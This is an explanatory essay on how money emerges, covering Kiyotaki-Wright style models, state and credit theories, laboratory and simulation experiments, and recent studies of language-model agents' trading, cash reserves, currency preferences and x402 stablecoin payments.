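In this version there are many kinds of goods, and nobody wants the kind they make. Goods spoil at once, so they cannot serve as money. A share M of the traders have one token each and cannot produce anything until they spend it. Traders again meet in random pairs. Let y be the chance that a trader who makes something you want also wants what you make, and let π be the chance that such a trader accepts tokens.

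Suppose first that production takes no effort or resources. You can barter with a fraction y of the producers whose goods you want, or buy from a fraction π of them if you hold a token. Accepting a token is therefore worthwhile if π is greater than y, that is, if the token is easier to exchange than your own product.

If a good costs k to make and is worth u to the person who consumes it, the token has to be somewhat more acceptable than that, because the seller bears the cost now and can buy something only later. The threshold becomes

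π* = y + rk / ((1 − M)(u − k)),

where r is the rate at which traders discount the future over one period, and a period is the average time it takes to meet a trader who makes something they want. Suppose y is 10%, u is 100, k is 20, r is 10% and half the traders hold tokens. The second term is then 2/40, or 5%, so the threshold is 15%.

A trader does better by accepting the token only if more than 15% of traders accept it. At 30%, the remaining traders would gain by accepting it too, while at 8%, those who accept it would do better to stop. So "everybody accepts" and "nobody accepts" are both stable, and the same people with the same tastes could end up in either. At exactly 15%, each trader is indifferent, but a small change in either direction would lead the whole economy to one of those two outcomes.

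The assumption that token holders cannot work is somewhat artificial, since a plumber with money in the bank can still fix boilers. Rupert and colleagues also analyze a version in which token holders can work. Accepting a token then no longer means giving up the chance to barter, and with the same numbers the threshold falls to about 6%. If production costs nothing, any nonzero chance that others will accept the token is enough. But even in this version, nobody should accept the token if nobody else ever will.

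An asset that is useful in itself can escape this trap. Suppose that, in the version where token holders cannot work, each token also pays its holder a dividend. With the numbers above, a dividend of more than 6 per period makes the token worth accepting even if no one else will ever take it, because it covers the 4 per period that the holder could have earned by bartering and the 2 of interest on the cost of production. Menger's salt got started in a similar way, because some people wanted to eat it. However, if the dividend is above 54, the token is too useful to serve as money, because holders would rather keep it than spend it and it stops circulating.

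Keeping a convention going is much easier than starting one. If everyone already accepts the token, they will keep accepting it even if holding it costs up to 34 per period, about a third of the value of a good worth 100. *A Contribution to the Pure Theory of Money* (Kiyotaki, 1989) similarly found that a token can keep its value despite storage costs, transaction costs and taxes on its use.

For agents with different goals, these results are more relevant than the tea example, because nobody in the token model wants the token for itself. A trader's tastes determine what they will buy with the token but don't directly affect whether they should accept it. The traders need to share a market where they can expect to meet one another, or at least other people who accept the same token.

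### Which asset wins

The models predict that traders who cannot easily barter may converge on one or more assets, but often do not predict which. For example, both tea and cheese serve as media of exchange when millers speculate. In Kiyotaki and Wright's 1993 paper, several tokens can also circulate at once.

In their 1989 paper, Kiyotaki and Wright conclude that the choice of medium depends on both the properties of the goods and people's beliefs. If cheese has the lowest storage cost of the three goods and tea the highest, there is always a steady state in which cheese and flour serve as media of exchange. For some storage costs, there is also one in which tea and flour do. At those costs, the same traders could use either cheese or tea alongside flour, depending on what they expect one another to accept.

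The mix of traders also affects which goods circulate. Bonetto and Iacopetta describe a result by Wright (1995) for the original storage costs, where tea is the cheapest to store. If there are relatively many tea growers, two steady states are possible. In one, tea and cheese circulate. In the other, every type of trader does the opposite of what it does in the first, and flour is the only medium of exchange.

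Bonetto and Iacopetta add tokens to this economy, along with a government that randomly confiscates some of them, which works like a tax on holding money. In one of their cases, 30% of traders hold tokens and the confiscation rate is 10%. Cheesemakers who have tea then refuse to exchange it for tokens. At 6%, they may keep refusing, or everyone may come to prefer tokens to every good they don't want to consume. Below 5%, only the second outcome is possible. So a moderate improvement in an asset may have little effect if people don't expect others to respond, but a large enough improvement can rule out the old outcome.

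Past habits probably guide traders' expectations in practice, since everyone can see what traders accepted last year, but they do not always determine the outcome. Bonetto and Iacopetta also found two economies with identical parameters and starting positions that reach different steady states. To predict which steady state such an economy would reach, an observer would need to know what the traders expected of one another, as well as their tastes, costs and current holdings.

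Chance can affect which good traders settle on, even if they don't form complicated expectations. In *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, Samanidou, Zschischang and colleagues describe a simulation by Donangelo and Sneppen in which traders start with random collections of products and barter to fill the gaps. Each trader remembers how often others have recently asked for each product. The more often a product has been requested, the more likely the trader is to accept another unit of it, even with one already in stock. One product comes to serve as money, although nothing about it was special at the start, and another can later replace it. Menger expected the most saleable good to become money, but in this simulation a good becomes the most saleable partly by luck.

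An asset's properties still matter. *Existence of Steady States With Positive Consumption in the Kiyotaki-Wright Model* (1991) proves that, for any number of goods, there is a steady state in which everyone accepts an object that is among the cheapest to hold. A low holding cost therefore ensures that an asset could become money, but not that it will. An asset with a very high holding cost, such as one above 34 in the token example, cannot become money.

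Random meetings are a simplification, since people who want bread normally go to a baker. This may not matter much for the main conclusion. *Beyond Search* presents a model meant to improve on random matching, and that model also produces a universal medium of exchange without assuming beforehand that one object will have that role. A more serious limitation is that proving an outcome is stable does not show that traders would find it. Experiments with people and with learning programs test whether they do.

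A newcomer to a market has a much simpler choice than the first traders did. An AI agent that deals mainly with people who already accept dollars is far above the threshold for accepting them too, whatever other AI agents do. The outcome is much harder to predict from the models if agents trade mostly with one another and no asset is already widely accepted.

### Money from states and debts

Many scholars reject the idea that money grew out of barter. One alternative is the state theory, which the German economist Georg Knapp published in 1905. Ferraciolli and Araújo (2025), in *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money*, trace the disagreement to disputes that began in the 1890s between Menger's school and German historical economists. Current supporters of the state theory emphasize authority and coercion, and argue that governments established money as the tokens people had to use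 to pay their taxes.

The credit theory is another alternative. In *What is Money?*, Innes (1913) responds to Adam Smith's example of a butcher who already has enough bread and beer, so the baker and the brewer have nothing to offer him for meat. Innes argues that the butcher could accept a written acknowledgement of the debt instead. If other villagers trust the baker to redeem such notes in bread, the notes will serve as currency and nobody needs a special commodity.

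Smith had also cited dried cod as money in Newfoundland. According to Innes, the fishers there sold their catch to traders at a market price in pounds, shillings and pence. The traders credited the amount in their books, and the fishers bought supplies with this credit. Innes thought that cod could not have been the medium of exchange, because the traders would then have been paying for cod with cod.

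*Has the barter theory of the origins of money been rejected?* (Ganev, 2025) argues that Menger's story requires only that some people sometimes exchanged goods directly, not that a whole economy was based on barter. It also shows that the evidence against barter economies is weaker than a well-known quotation suggests. The anthropologist Caroline Humphrey wrote in 1985 that "no example of a barter economy, pure and simple, has ever been described", and David Graeber later cited this as definitive in a widely read book on debt. Humphrey's own study covered one Himalayan people, the Lhomi, who had gone back to barter after using money. Within a page of that sentence, she made the weaker claim that barter was very rare as a dominant system, and the source she cited for this named three regions where it might have been dominant.

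This is a fair defence against the charge that anthropologists have refuted the barter story, but it does little to show that the story is true. As Ganev notes, nobody has worked out which archaeological traces would distinguish barter from gifts or tribute. Econlib (2012) identifies three claims in Graeber's book and argues that not all of them are compatible: that credit came before spot trades, that units for measuring value came before media of exchange, and that barter was rare within early societies. The anthropologist Maurer points out that Graeber also attacks what he calls the myth of primordial debt, so Graeber did not simply replace barter with debt as the origin of everything.

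Ferraciolli and Araújo object that many formal models treat the emergence of money in a simulation as though it explained how money arose in history. This seems right as a criticism of the models as history, but the convergence argument does not depend on how money arose. It requires only that traders often lack a double coincidence of wants and that each does better by accepting what others accept. Both conditions can hold in an economy that has never relied on barter.

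A state can influence which asset traders settle on. Suppose, in the token example with a threshold of 15%, a government taxes 20% of sellers and takes payment only in its own tokens, so these sellers always accept them. Because 20% exceeds the threshold, everyone else does better by accepting the tokens too, and "nobody accepts" is no longer a stable outcome. The feedback Menger described still operates, but on an asset the government chose. Menger accepted that states could improve money through coinage and legal standards, but denied that they had created it.

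A legal order may not be enough to make people accept a currency. Innes reports that one Carolingian king punished people who refused his coins by having a red-hot coin pressed onto their foreheads, which suggests that quite a few people refused. Later French kings commanded merchants to lower their prices and accept coins only at official values, and the markets emptied until the kings gave in. Private metal tokens circulated in England and France for centuries, although governments repeatedly tried to suppress them. Innes collected these cases to show that a coin's value did not come from its metal, but they are also evidence that acceptance depends on more than the law.

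Much of the convergence argument also applies to debts. If the butcher keeps the baker's note until he wants bread, the note is just delayed barter. If he uses it to buy a calf, the farmer has to consider whether anyone else will take it, as the astronomer did with salt. Notes from a debtor everyone trusts will be easier to pass on than notes from a stranger. Innes called a first-class credit the most valuable kind of property because it weighs nothing, costs little to protect and can be moved anywhere by a simple order. Menger thought largely the same properties made precious metals saleable.

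But traders who give one another credit may not need to converge on any single asset. Rupert and colleagues show that if everyone could see everyone else's past conduct, sufficiently patient traders could do without money. Each would produce for anyone who wanted their good, as long as everyone else had always done the same. After a single refusal, all of them would go back to trading only when two traders each wanted the other's good, and the prospect of losing so many trades would keep each of them producing. The Newfoundland fishers did not need a common asset for their everyday purchases either. Between selling their catch and buying supplies, they held a balance with a particular trader, which was useful only as long as that trader honoured it.

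## What experiments and markets show about holding liquid assets

In the model with flour, cheese and tea, millers know their chances of making each trade. Real millers would have to learn those chances from a few dozen trades, without knowing what anyone else would do.

Economists have studied this by paying people to play the models. The players usually come to share a medium of exchange, and fairly quickly if it costs nothing to hold. They are much slower to accept one that costs more to hold than what they already have, even when accepting it would earn them more. Computer programs that learn from experience have often had the same difficulty.

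### Millers who refused cheese

Ochs and Duffy (1999), in *Emergence of Money as a Medium of Exchange*, had people play the three-good model. Duffy later gave detailed results for five of these sessions, which had 108 players in total, split equally among millers, cheesemakers and tea growers. Players earned 100 points for getting the good they wanted, and lost 1 point for each round they held tea, 4 for flour and 9 for cheese. More points meant a better chance of winning a $10 prize.

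Each game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, which gave players the same reason to prefer early gains as a discount factor of 0.9 would. A session lasted about 100 rounds.

A miller therefore lost 5 more points per round by holding cheese instead of flour. Being able to trade cheese on more easily was worth at least 12 points by the formula in the last section, so every miller should have accepted cheese at every opportunity. But millers were willing to do so only 23% of the time in the first half of a session and 37% in the second half. The second-half figure ranged from 18% to 65% across sessions.

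Most players seem to have understood the game. Cheesemakers, who could save on storage by swapping cheese for tea, offered to do so about 95% of the time. Tea growers made some mistakes, offering tea for flour in 16% to 20% of cases when they should never have done so. But millers refused cheese far more often than that, and their refusals were not random. Some never tried cheese, while others started accepting it early and mostly kept doing so.

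Ochs and Duffy concluded that players relied mainly on their own past payoffs and gave less weight to how easily they could later trade a good away. This could explain why the millers were so slow. They knew from the start that cheese cost more to store, but a miller who had never held any had no experience of how readily tea growers would take it. Duffy notes that an earlier experiment by Brown (1996) also failed to produce the speculative trading the theory predicted.

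Duffy then tried two ways of making the advantage of cheese more obvious. In the first, the 18 players included eight tea growers and only four cheesemakers, so that millers would more often meet someone who wanted cheese. In the second, computer programs played all the cheesemakers and tea growers, and Duffy told the human millers exactly which trades the programs would accept. The table shows how often millers holding flour were willing to swap it for cheese.

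| Version of the experiment | Human players | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each type | 108 | 23% | 37% |
| More tea growers, fewer cheesemakers | 36 | 46% | 64% |
| Programs play everyone except the millers | 16 | 69% | 71% |

Both changes seem to have helped, though Duffy ran only two sessions of each, and results varied a lot between sessions. With the programs, millers accepted cheese about 83% of the time in one session and only about 53% in the other. They still refused often even though they did not have to guess what cheesemakers and tea growers would accept, so doubts about other people cannot be the whole reason for refusing a more liquid good.

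### Tokens that cost nothing to hold

Babutsidze, Bonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Money, inflation tax, and trading behavior*, ran a larger version with 270 people at Osaka University, in 15 sessions of 18. They added tokens that had no use, cost nothing to store and were worth nothing when the game ended. Depending on the version, 2, 6 or 10 of the 18 players started with a token instead of a good. Storing cheese cost 10 points more per round than storing flour, and getting the right good earned a player 100 points after subtracting the cost of producing a new one.

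The millers were again reluctant to take cheese. They were willing to accept it 36% and 24% of the time in the two versions where the researchers' main model predicts that they always will, and between 21% and 32% of the time in the three versions where it predicts that they never will. So whether accepting cheese was a good idea hardly affected their behaviour. Babutsidze and colleagues also point to a 2002 experiment in which cheese cost only one point more than flour to store. Even there, millers in some versions accepted it only about half the time or less.

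Tokens did much better. When there was no risk of losing them, players holding their own product agreed to swap it for a token in 73% to 94% of cases. The number of tokens in circulation made no clear difference.

In two further versions, a simulated government confiscated each token with 8% probability per round. This made tokens costly to hold, and players became less willing to accept them. Tea growers, whose tea was cheap to store, offered it for tokens in 54% and 50% of cases, down from 73% and 83% in the matching versions without confiscation. Cheesemakers holding cheese, the most expensive good to store, still took tokens at least 86% of the time.

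These responses are roughly what one would expect from Keynes's sum, since players compared the carrying cost of the token with that of the good they already had. But they responded gradually, whereas the model has sharp thresholds. For example, it predicts that no cheesemaker holding tea will exchange it for a token when the government is confiscating tokens. In the laboratory, players still offered to make this exchange at 35% of opportunities in one version and 23% in another. Acceptance fell during one of these versions, so the players may have been learning.

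### Whether people accept tokens for the right reason

People might accept a worthless token out of habit or to help the person offering it, in which case we would learn little about liquidity from experiments like these. In *Is Money Essential?*, Jiang, Norman and colleagues (2023) designed a very short game to test this possibility.

Three players take part in two meetings. In the first, player 1 has a token and wants a good that player 2 can produce. In the second, player 2 wants a good from player 3, and can offer the token if player 1 has handed it over. A player loses 1 point by producing a good and gains 3 by receiving one. The game ends after the second meeting, and the token is then worthless.

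If the producers know which meeting they are in, player 3 has no reason to accept the token, because there is nobody left to give it to. Player 2 can foresee this, so player 2 has no reason to accept it either. In the other version, producers don't know whether they are player 2 or player 3. If everyone accepts tokens, a producer who takes one has an even chance of being able to spend it, so the expected gain is

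½ × (3 − 1) + ½ × (−1) = 0.5 points.

In this version, then, it makes sense to accept the token if you think others will.

The two versions of the game differed only in what the producers knew. When players could benefit from accepting tokens, they produced the good in 52% of meetings, compared with 28% when nobody had a token. When they could not benefit, they produced in 35%, falling from 43% in the first five rounds to 32% in the last five. Habit or generosity therefore explains some of the trade, since people sometimes produced for nothing, but they traded more when they had a real chance of passing the token on.

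Jiang and colleagues also gave some groups a written suggestion to produce only in return for a token. Where following it was in each player's interest, production rose from 52% to 62% of meetings, though this increase is not very certain because each version had only four sessions. Where producers would lose by following it, the suggestion had no significant effect. Such a suggestion could be easy to give to AI agents, because a developer can put the same default instruction into thousands of them. It would probably work best if following it also benefited each agent.

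### Money instead of gifts

In the last section, sufficiently patient traders could do without money if they all produced for one another and stopped when somebody refused. *Gift Exchange versus Monetary Exchange* (Duffy and Puzzello, 2013) tested whether people would choose this arrangement. Participants played in groups of 6 or 14 and received tokens with no use of their own. By design, the best gift arrangement would earn the group more than trading with tokens.

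In each round, the players first met in random pairs. One player in each pair asked for some amount of a good and could offer tokens for it, and the other accepted or refused. Everyone then went to a common market, where they could buy or sell a different good for tokens. Players who had run out of tokens could get more there, and those with too many could spend them.

More than 95% of the proposals that producers accepted included tokens. When Duffy and Puzzello removed the tokens, people gave one another only small amounts of goods and earned less overall. Babutsidze and colleagues made a similar comparison in the Osaka experiment. In the version with the fewest tokens, players consumed 94% as much as the model predicts for trade with money, but only 61% as much as it predicts for gift exchange.

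The players in Duffy and Puzzello's experiment agreed on what to use as money but often failed to agree on a price. Producers accepted only 51% of proposals in the groups of six and 41% in the groups of 14, largely because buyers offered too few tokens for the amount they wanted. As a result, players earned less than half of the highest possible payoff. Trading with tokens exactly as the theory predicts would have earned them about 95% of it.

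Money may also matter less in very small groups. Duffy and Puzzello discuss a study by Camera and Casari in which adding worthless tickets did not increase cooperation on average in groups of four. Four people may find it easier than 14 to rely on one another's good behaviour.

### Currencies that nobody planned

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which object could serve as money. In *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (1945), the economist R. A. Radford described a well-known case from his own time as a prisoner of war, in which people chose for themselves. Prisoners received similar Red Cross parcels of food and cigarettes but had different tastes, so they began to barter. Soon even nonsmokers sold food for cigarettes, because they could use the cigarettes to buy something else later.

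Cigarettes had most of the properties on Menger's list, as they were fairly durable, easy to carry and convenient for small payments. Their main drawback as money was that people also smoked them, so when deliveries stopped, the supply shrank, prices fell and trade partly went back to barter. The token model had a similar result, in which an asset can be too useful to work well as money.

A currency also emerged in the online game Diablo II, whose players collect and trade items. *Endogenous Currency Formation in An Online Environment* traces the currency's emergence through records from a message board where players arranged trades. It finds that difficulties in exchanging goods mattered more than difficulties in knowing about them. A companion paper, *Currency Emergence in Absence of State Influence*, uses the same case to compare Menger's theory with the state theory of money.

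The prisoners and the players accepted their currency without needing it to pay taxes, so the state theory cannot be right about every case. But everyone involved had grown up using money, so these cases show only that people who already understand money can recreate it without being told to, not that they would invent it. For AI agents trained on human writing, recreating money may be more relevant than inventing it, since they also start with a great deal of information about money.

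### What investors, firms and governments give up

Outside the laboratory, researchers can estimate how much people pay for liquidity by comparing the returns on similar assets. Investors accept a lower return on US government bonds (Treasuries) partly because they are easy to sell.

In *The Aggregate Demand for Treasury Debt* (2012), Arvind Krishnamurthy and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found that the gap between the yields on Treasuries and on high-grade corporate bonds is larger when Treasuries are scarce. They estimated that the liquidity and safety of Treasuries lowered their yields by an average of 0.73 percentage points between 1926 and 2008. An investor who kept $10,000 in Treasuries therefore gave up about $73 a year.

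Part of that sum pays for safety, since even a very sound company might fail to repay its debts. A later study, *Risk-Free Interest Rates* (2022) by Jules van Binsbergen, William Diamond and Marco Grotteria, compared Treasuries with combinations of stock-index options that pay a fixed amount whatever the index does. Those combinations are also very safe, so the gap in returns should mostly reflect the convenience of holding Treasuries. The gap was about 0.4 percentage points, and roughly four times as large during the financial crisis. That fits the idea that liquidity is worth more when people are less sure what they will need.

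Uncertainty also seems to affect what firms hold. *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?* (Thomas Bates, Kathleen Kahle and René Stulz, 2009) reports that the average cash holdings of US industrial firms rose from 10.5% of assets in 1980 to 23.2% in 2006. One important reason was that their cash flows had become riskier, but firms had also cut their inventories and were spending more on research.

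This is perhaps the closest human parallel to the three agents with $10,000 each. A drug developer and a maker of machine tools need very different things, but both tend to keep more cash when their income becomes harder to predict. Even in 2006, though, the average firm held more than three-quarters of its assets in forms other than cash. Firms keep some cash but put most of their wealth into whatever their own business requires.

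Governments' foreign reserves also show partial convergence. According to International Monetary Fund figures, dollars made up roughly 57% of the reserves whose currency governments disclosed in 2025, and the euro was second at about 20%. Reserves are a special case because governments hold them mainly to make international payments and support their currencies. Governments also have political reasons to prefer some currencies over others, so the dollar's share reflects more than its liquidity.

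### Programs that learned by trial and error

Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent ran the first test with artificial agents in 1990, soon after the three-good model appeared. They had 150 simple programs, 50 of each type, trade flour, cheese and tea. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, which recreates this work, explains how the programs learned.

Each type of trader has a list of rules such as "if I hold tea and my partner holds cheese, propose a trade". In one version, the list contains all 72 possible trading rules of this form and 12 rules about when to consume. Every rule has a score based on its past results, and when several rules apply, the trader follows the one with the highest score. A rule that leads to consumption gets credit for the payoff, and some of that credit goes to the trading rule that made the consumption possible. Credit then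 goes from that trading rule to the consumption rule used in the period before. After many trades, a decision can get some of the credit for a benefit that came only later.

The programs started with no understanding of trade and had to learn even to consume the good they wanted. They still learned fundamental trading, in which tea serves as the medium of exchange, and learned to accept a token that was useless in itself and cost nothing to store. But Duffy reports that when storage costs made it worthwhile for millers to accept cheese, the programs playing millers had still not learned to do so after 1,000 periods.

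Duffy describes two later attempts that succeeded. Başçi (1999) used 60 programs, made cheese cheaper to store relative to flour, and let some programs copy strategies that had worked well across the population. Neither change made much difference on its own, but with both, up to 89% of runs reached the speculative outcome within 1,000 periods. Staudinger (1998) used a method that repeatedly combines and alters the most successful strategies. If the difference in storage costs was small enough, millers always learned to accept cheese within 5,000 periods, about 50 times as long as a laboratory session.

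Başçi's result supports Menger's view that imitation helps a medium of exchange spread. A miller who learns only from experience has to pay to store cheese before finding out that this is worthwhile, but one who can see how others have done may not have to. AI agents that share what they have learned might therefore converge faster than agents that learn alone.

Simulations of this kind show more about how agents come to exchange an asset than about why they would keep a reserve of it. Ferraciolli and Araújo compare five groups of models in which money emerges, but four of the groups leave out, or appear to leave out, the uncertainty that makes a reserve worth keeping.

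By 2022, more capable programs could learn to barter without being given a list of possible rules. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained agents that had to find fruit, carry it and offer it to one another in a simulated world. Prices mostly moved as economists would expect when fruit became scarcer or more popular. Some agents became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive.

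However, this experiment did not test whether money would emerge. It included only two fruits, and each agent was good at producing one and preferred the other (DeepMind, 2022). Apple growers and banana growers each wanted what the other produced, so they did not need a medium of exchange.

### Language-model agents

Unlike all these programs, language models can explain what money is before they make any trades. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit Krishnan and Imas tested whether this ability is enough for a group of models to create money. Each agent started with one good and wanted another. There were as many goods as agents, and each agent could take one action per round. An agent succeeded if it got the good it wanted.

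Barter worked when there were very few agents, but with 8 to 12 of them, fewer than half of the transactions succeeded. Adding a central planner helped only slightly. Krishnan and Imas then let the agents issue IOUs, which they could have passed on as currency. When discussing the problem, the agents recognised that using IOUs as money would be sensible, but they did not do it.

Finally, the researchers set up an exchange with money, where agents could post bids and offers. Every agent then got what it wanted. With eight agents, this took 23 messages to the exchange and 23 back.

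Krishnan and Imas conclude that an economy of AI agents needs deliberately designed institutions. Their results suggest this for the models they used, but the last step introduced money and a central marketplace together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The failure of the IOUs is also not very surprising. If every agent can issue its own IOU, there are as many possible currencies as agents, with no obvious one to adopt. In the token model, an agent is right to refuse a token that nobody else accepts, so an agent could understand money perfectly well and still refuse the first IOU it was offered.

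This is difficult to compare with the human experiments because people there had a single kind of token and many rounds to learn. A fairer test would give language-model agents one token, with no exchange to help them, and enough time to see what others accept. More capable models might also do better at agreeing on a currency in advance.

Agents may also have little to trade. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports that language-model agents in worlds without production made no substantive transfers to one another.

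Even with a currency and a marketplace, agents have to settle on prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) put language-model agents in a double auction, an experiment economists have often run with people, in which buyers and sellers both announce the prices they will accept. The agents' markets did not always reach the price at which supply equals demand, and they converged on it less well than human markets do. So a group of agents could all accept the same money and still miss many worthwhile trades, much as Duffy and Puzzello's players did.

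## Money: would AI agents hold it, and in what form

How much money an agent keeps depends largely on who pays its expenses. An agent can accept money in every trade and still keep almost none of it.

### Reasons to keep a balance

The furniture seller has little need to save if the retailer always tops up its budget. An agent that must pay its own bills out of uncertain sales has more reason to save, since one bad month could leave it unable to pay for something it needs.

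Suppose the furniture seller has $10,000 and must fund itself this month. Sales will probably cover its bills, but there is a 15% chance it will be $1,000 short, a 4% chance it will be $3,000 short and a 1% chance it will be $10,000 short. If it misses a payment, the marketplace suspends its shop and it loses $5,000 in sales. Every $100 it keeps in cash earns $4 a month less than $100 spent on stock, but it cannot sell stock quickly enough to pay an urgent bill.

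| Cash reserve | Profit given up | Chance of a missed payment | Average loss from missed payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 20% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | $40 | 5% | $250 | $290 |
| $3,000 | $120 | 1% | $50 | $170 |
| $10,000 | $400 | 0% | $0 | $400 |

The furniture seller should keep $3,000 in cash and spend the other $7,000 on stock. Keeping everything in cash is better than having no reserve, but it gives up too much profit to guard against a very unlikely shortfall.

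An agent with a fairly reliable principal doesn't need even a small cash reserve. If the retailer would cover any shortfall 95% of the time, holding the first $1,000 in cash would still reduce profit by $40 but prevent an average loss of only $37.50.

The reserve should be much larger if running out of money is a disaster. Suppose a missed payment would permanently close the shop, which is worth $100,000. Adding the last $7,000 to the reserve costs $280 and prevents an average loss of $1,000, so the furniture seller should keep all $10,000 in cash. If going bankrupt would permanently prevent an agent from reaching its final goal, it would have a similar reason to hold a lot of money, whatever that goal was.

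*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put language models in roughly this position. Each model started with ¥100,000 (about $14,000) and ran up to four simulated online shops for a year, trying to finish with as much money as possible. It had to buy stock before selling it and then wait for customers' payments to clear, so cash came back weeks after the model spent it. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, and four of the 18 models accounted for all ten. Large cash buffers helped the models survive but limited their growth, much as in the table. The highest earner, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished with an average of about ¥1.43 million.

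Agents can also understand that they need a reserve and still manage it badly. *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* (2025), a Bank of Canada paper, tested one of ChatGPT's reasoning models on simulated payments between banks. Without special training, the model kept precautionary buffers much as a careful cash manager would, but the scenarios lasted a day at most. In a longer simulation, described in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-397B ran a company's finances. Cash fell for months while the model produced more and more forecasts. It requested emergency funds only in month 33, when the company had $261,000 left, although raising money took one to six months.

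A principal with many agents can often save money by keeping one reserve for all of them. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10% chance of needing $1,000 this month. If each must be able to pay from its own wallet, they need $100,000 in total. If their needs are independent, a shared account with $18,000 will be enough more than 99% of the time. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared account of this kind and estimates that it would reduce idle balances by 52% to 77%. The saving is smaller when agents tend to need money at the same time, as agents running on the same model might.

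In the available data, agents' wallets look more like spending allowances than savings accounts. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports figures from the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis for wallets that use x402, a system for automatic payments online. In late 2025, the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment was 73 days. By the third quarter of 2026, it had fallen to 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis tracked received another deposit within 30 days, so developers seem to be topping them up regularly. But these figures don't show how much money stayed in the wallets.

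### What language models say they would choose

Some agents will still need a reserve, and they could keep it in several kinds of money. *Which money do AI agents prefer?* (Danielian, Brown and colleagues, 2026), published in March by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a US research organisation, tested which kinds language models would choose. The researchers told 36 models to act as autonomous economic agents and gave them 28 scenarios, such as preserving purchasing power for several years or paying for a service. The scenarios named no currency and listed no options. Each model answered each scenario nine times, for a total of 9,072 responses.

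The models chose bitcoin, a cryptocurrency with a fixed maximum supply and no issuer, in 48.3% of responses. They chose stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep them worth one unit of an ordinary currency, in 33.2%, and ordinary cash or bank money in only 8.9%. The answers depended heavily on what the money was for.

| Choice | Saving | Payments | Stating prices | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
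| Bitcoin | 79.1% | 36.0% | 47.0% | 30.9% |
| Stablecoins | 6.7% | 53.2% | 29.5% | 43.4% |
| Cash and bank money | 6.0% | 5.1% | 15.7% | 8.8% |
| Units of compute or energy | 0% | 0% | 3.8% | 0% |

Units of compute or energy, such as GPU-hours and kilowatt-hours, came up in 86 responses (0.9% of the total). All 86 were about how to state prices, and none of the models proposed these units when the scenario was about saving. People can state prices in a unit they don't hold, as when a contract sets rent in dollars and the tenant pays in euros, so these responses give almost no support to the idea that agents would save in compute.

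The study's main finding was that the models preferred "digitally-native" money to traditional money in about 91% of responses with a clear answer. That figure treats dollar stablecoins as an alternative to the dollar, although each is meant to be worth exactly one dollar. If we instead count stablecoins as ordinary currency, along with cash and bank money, ordinary currency makes up 42% of all responses and 58% of those about payments.

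The publisher, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, also has an interest in the result. In its press release, *Study* (2026), the institute predicted growing demand for bitcoin payment systems and told policymakers to prepare for it. David Zell, who co-wrote the study, previously directed policy at the bitcoin company BTC Inc. These interests are a reason to look closely at the study's design, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

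The study has fewer than 9,072 independent pieces of evidence. The nine repetitions used different random seeds and three settings for how much a model's answers vary, but bitcoin's share stayed between 48.1% and 48.7% at all three settings. Counting 1,008 answers, one for each model and scenario, would be closer to the truth, though many of the models are also closely related.

The company that made a model mattered much more than those settings. Anthropic's models chose bitcoin 68% of the time on average and OpenAI's 26%. Claude Opus 4.5 chose it in 91.3% of responses, while GPT-5.2 chose it in 18.3% and split most of the rest almost evenly between stablecoins and bank money. This much disagreement would be surprising if the models were only working out which money suits an autonomous agent. They may have been repeating arguments from their training text. The reasons they gave for saving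 in bitcoin were its fixed supply, its independence from institutions and owners' ability to hold it themselves, which are standard arguments among its supporters.

The models also had nothing to lose if the price of bitcoin fell, and they did not have to find a seller who would accept it.

A separate test suggests that the instruction to act as an autonomous agent had a large effect. Wu (2026), in *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rank eight assets, including cash, bank deposits, US Treasury bills, gold and bitcoin. Bitcoin's average rank was 5.0 when the question was about reliability as money and 5.4 when it was about storing value. When the question was about an autonomous economic agent, bitcoin's average rank rose to 1.2, and every usable answer put it in the top three.

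The models could have had a good reason to rank bitcoin above a bank deposit, since an agent acting alone cannot open a bank account but can control a bitcoin wallet. However, Wu's list did not include a stablecoin, which an agent can hold in the same way. The ranking therefore does not show that bitcoin would rank above a dollar stablecoin.

Wu also found that the models' rankings depended more on an asset's properties than on its name. When Wu swapped the descriptions of bitcoin and Treasury bills, bitcoin rose by up to two places. An invented asset called "Bitstone", with bitcoin's properties, ranked about as high as bitcoin. The models favoured assets with high liquidity, a long history and government backing. Menger's list of what makes goods saleable would lead to similar judgements on liquidity, although he gave governments a smaller role.

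### What software pays with

Actual payments look quite different. The best public data come from x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When an agent requests data from a paid weather service, for example, the service replies with a price and the web's old "payment required" code, 402. The agent then repeats its request with a signed authorisation to move the money. A third party, called a facilitator, checks the authorisation, records the payment on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and pays the transaction fee.

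*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, found 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. They totaled $52.7 million, an average of about 26 cents each. USDC, a dollar stablecoin from Circle, accounted for 99.6% of the value.

Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments by the third quarter of 2026 on Base alone, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. According to Grigera Naón, more than 87% of them were for less than 10 cents. Card fees on payments that small can exceed the price of the service, which is one reason to use a stablecoin. But payments of $1 or more made up 95% of the value on Base, according to a Chainalysis analysis cited by TFTC, a bitcoin-focused outlet.

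Most of this money probably did not come from AI agents. An ordinary script can use x402 as easily as an agent can, and the two leave identical records. Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then used two tests to estimate how much of that came from agents.

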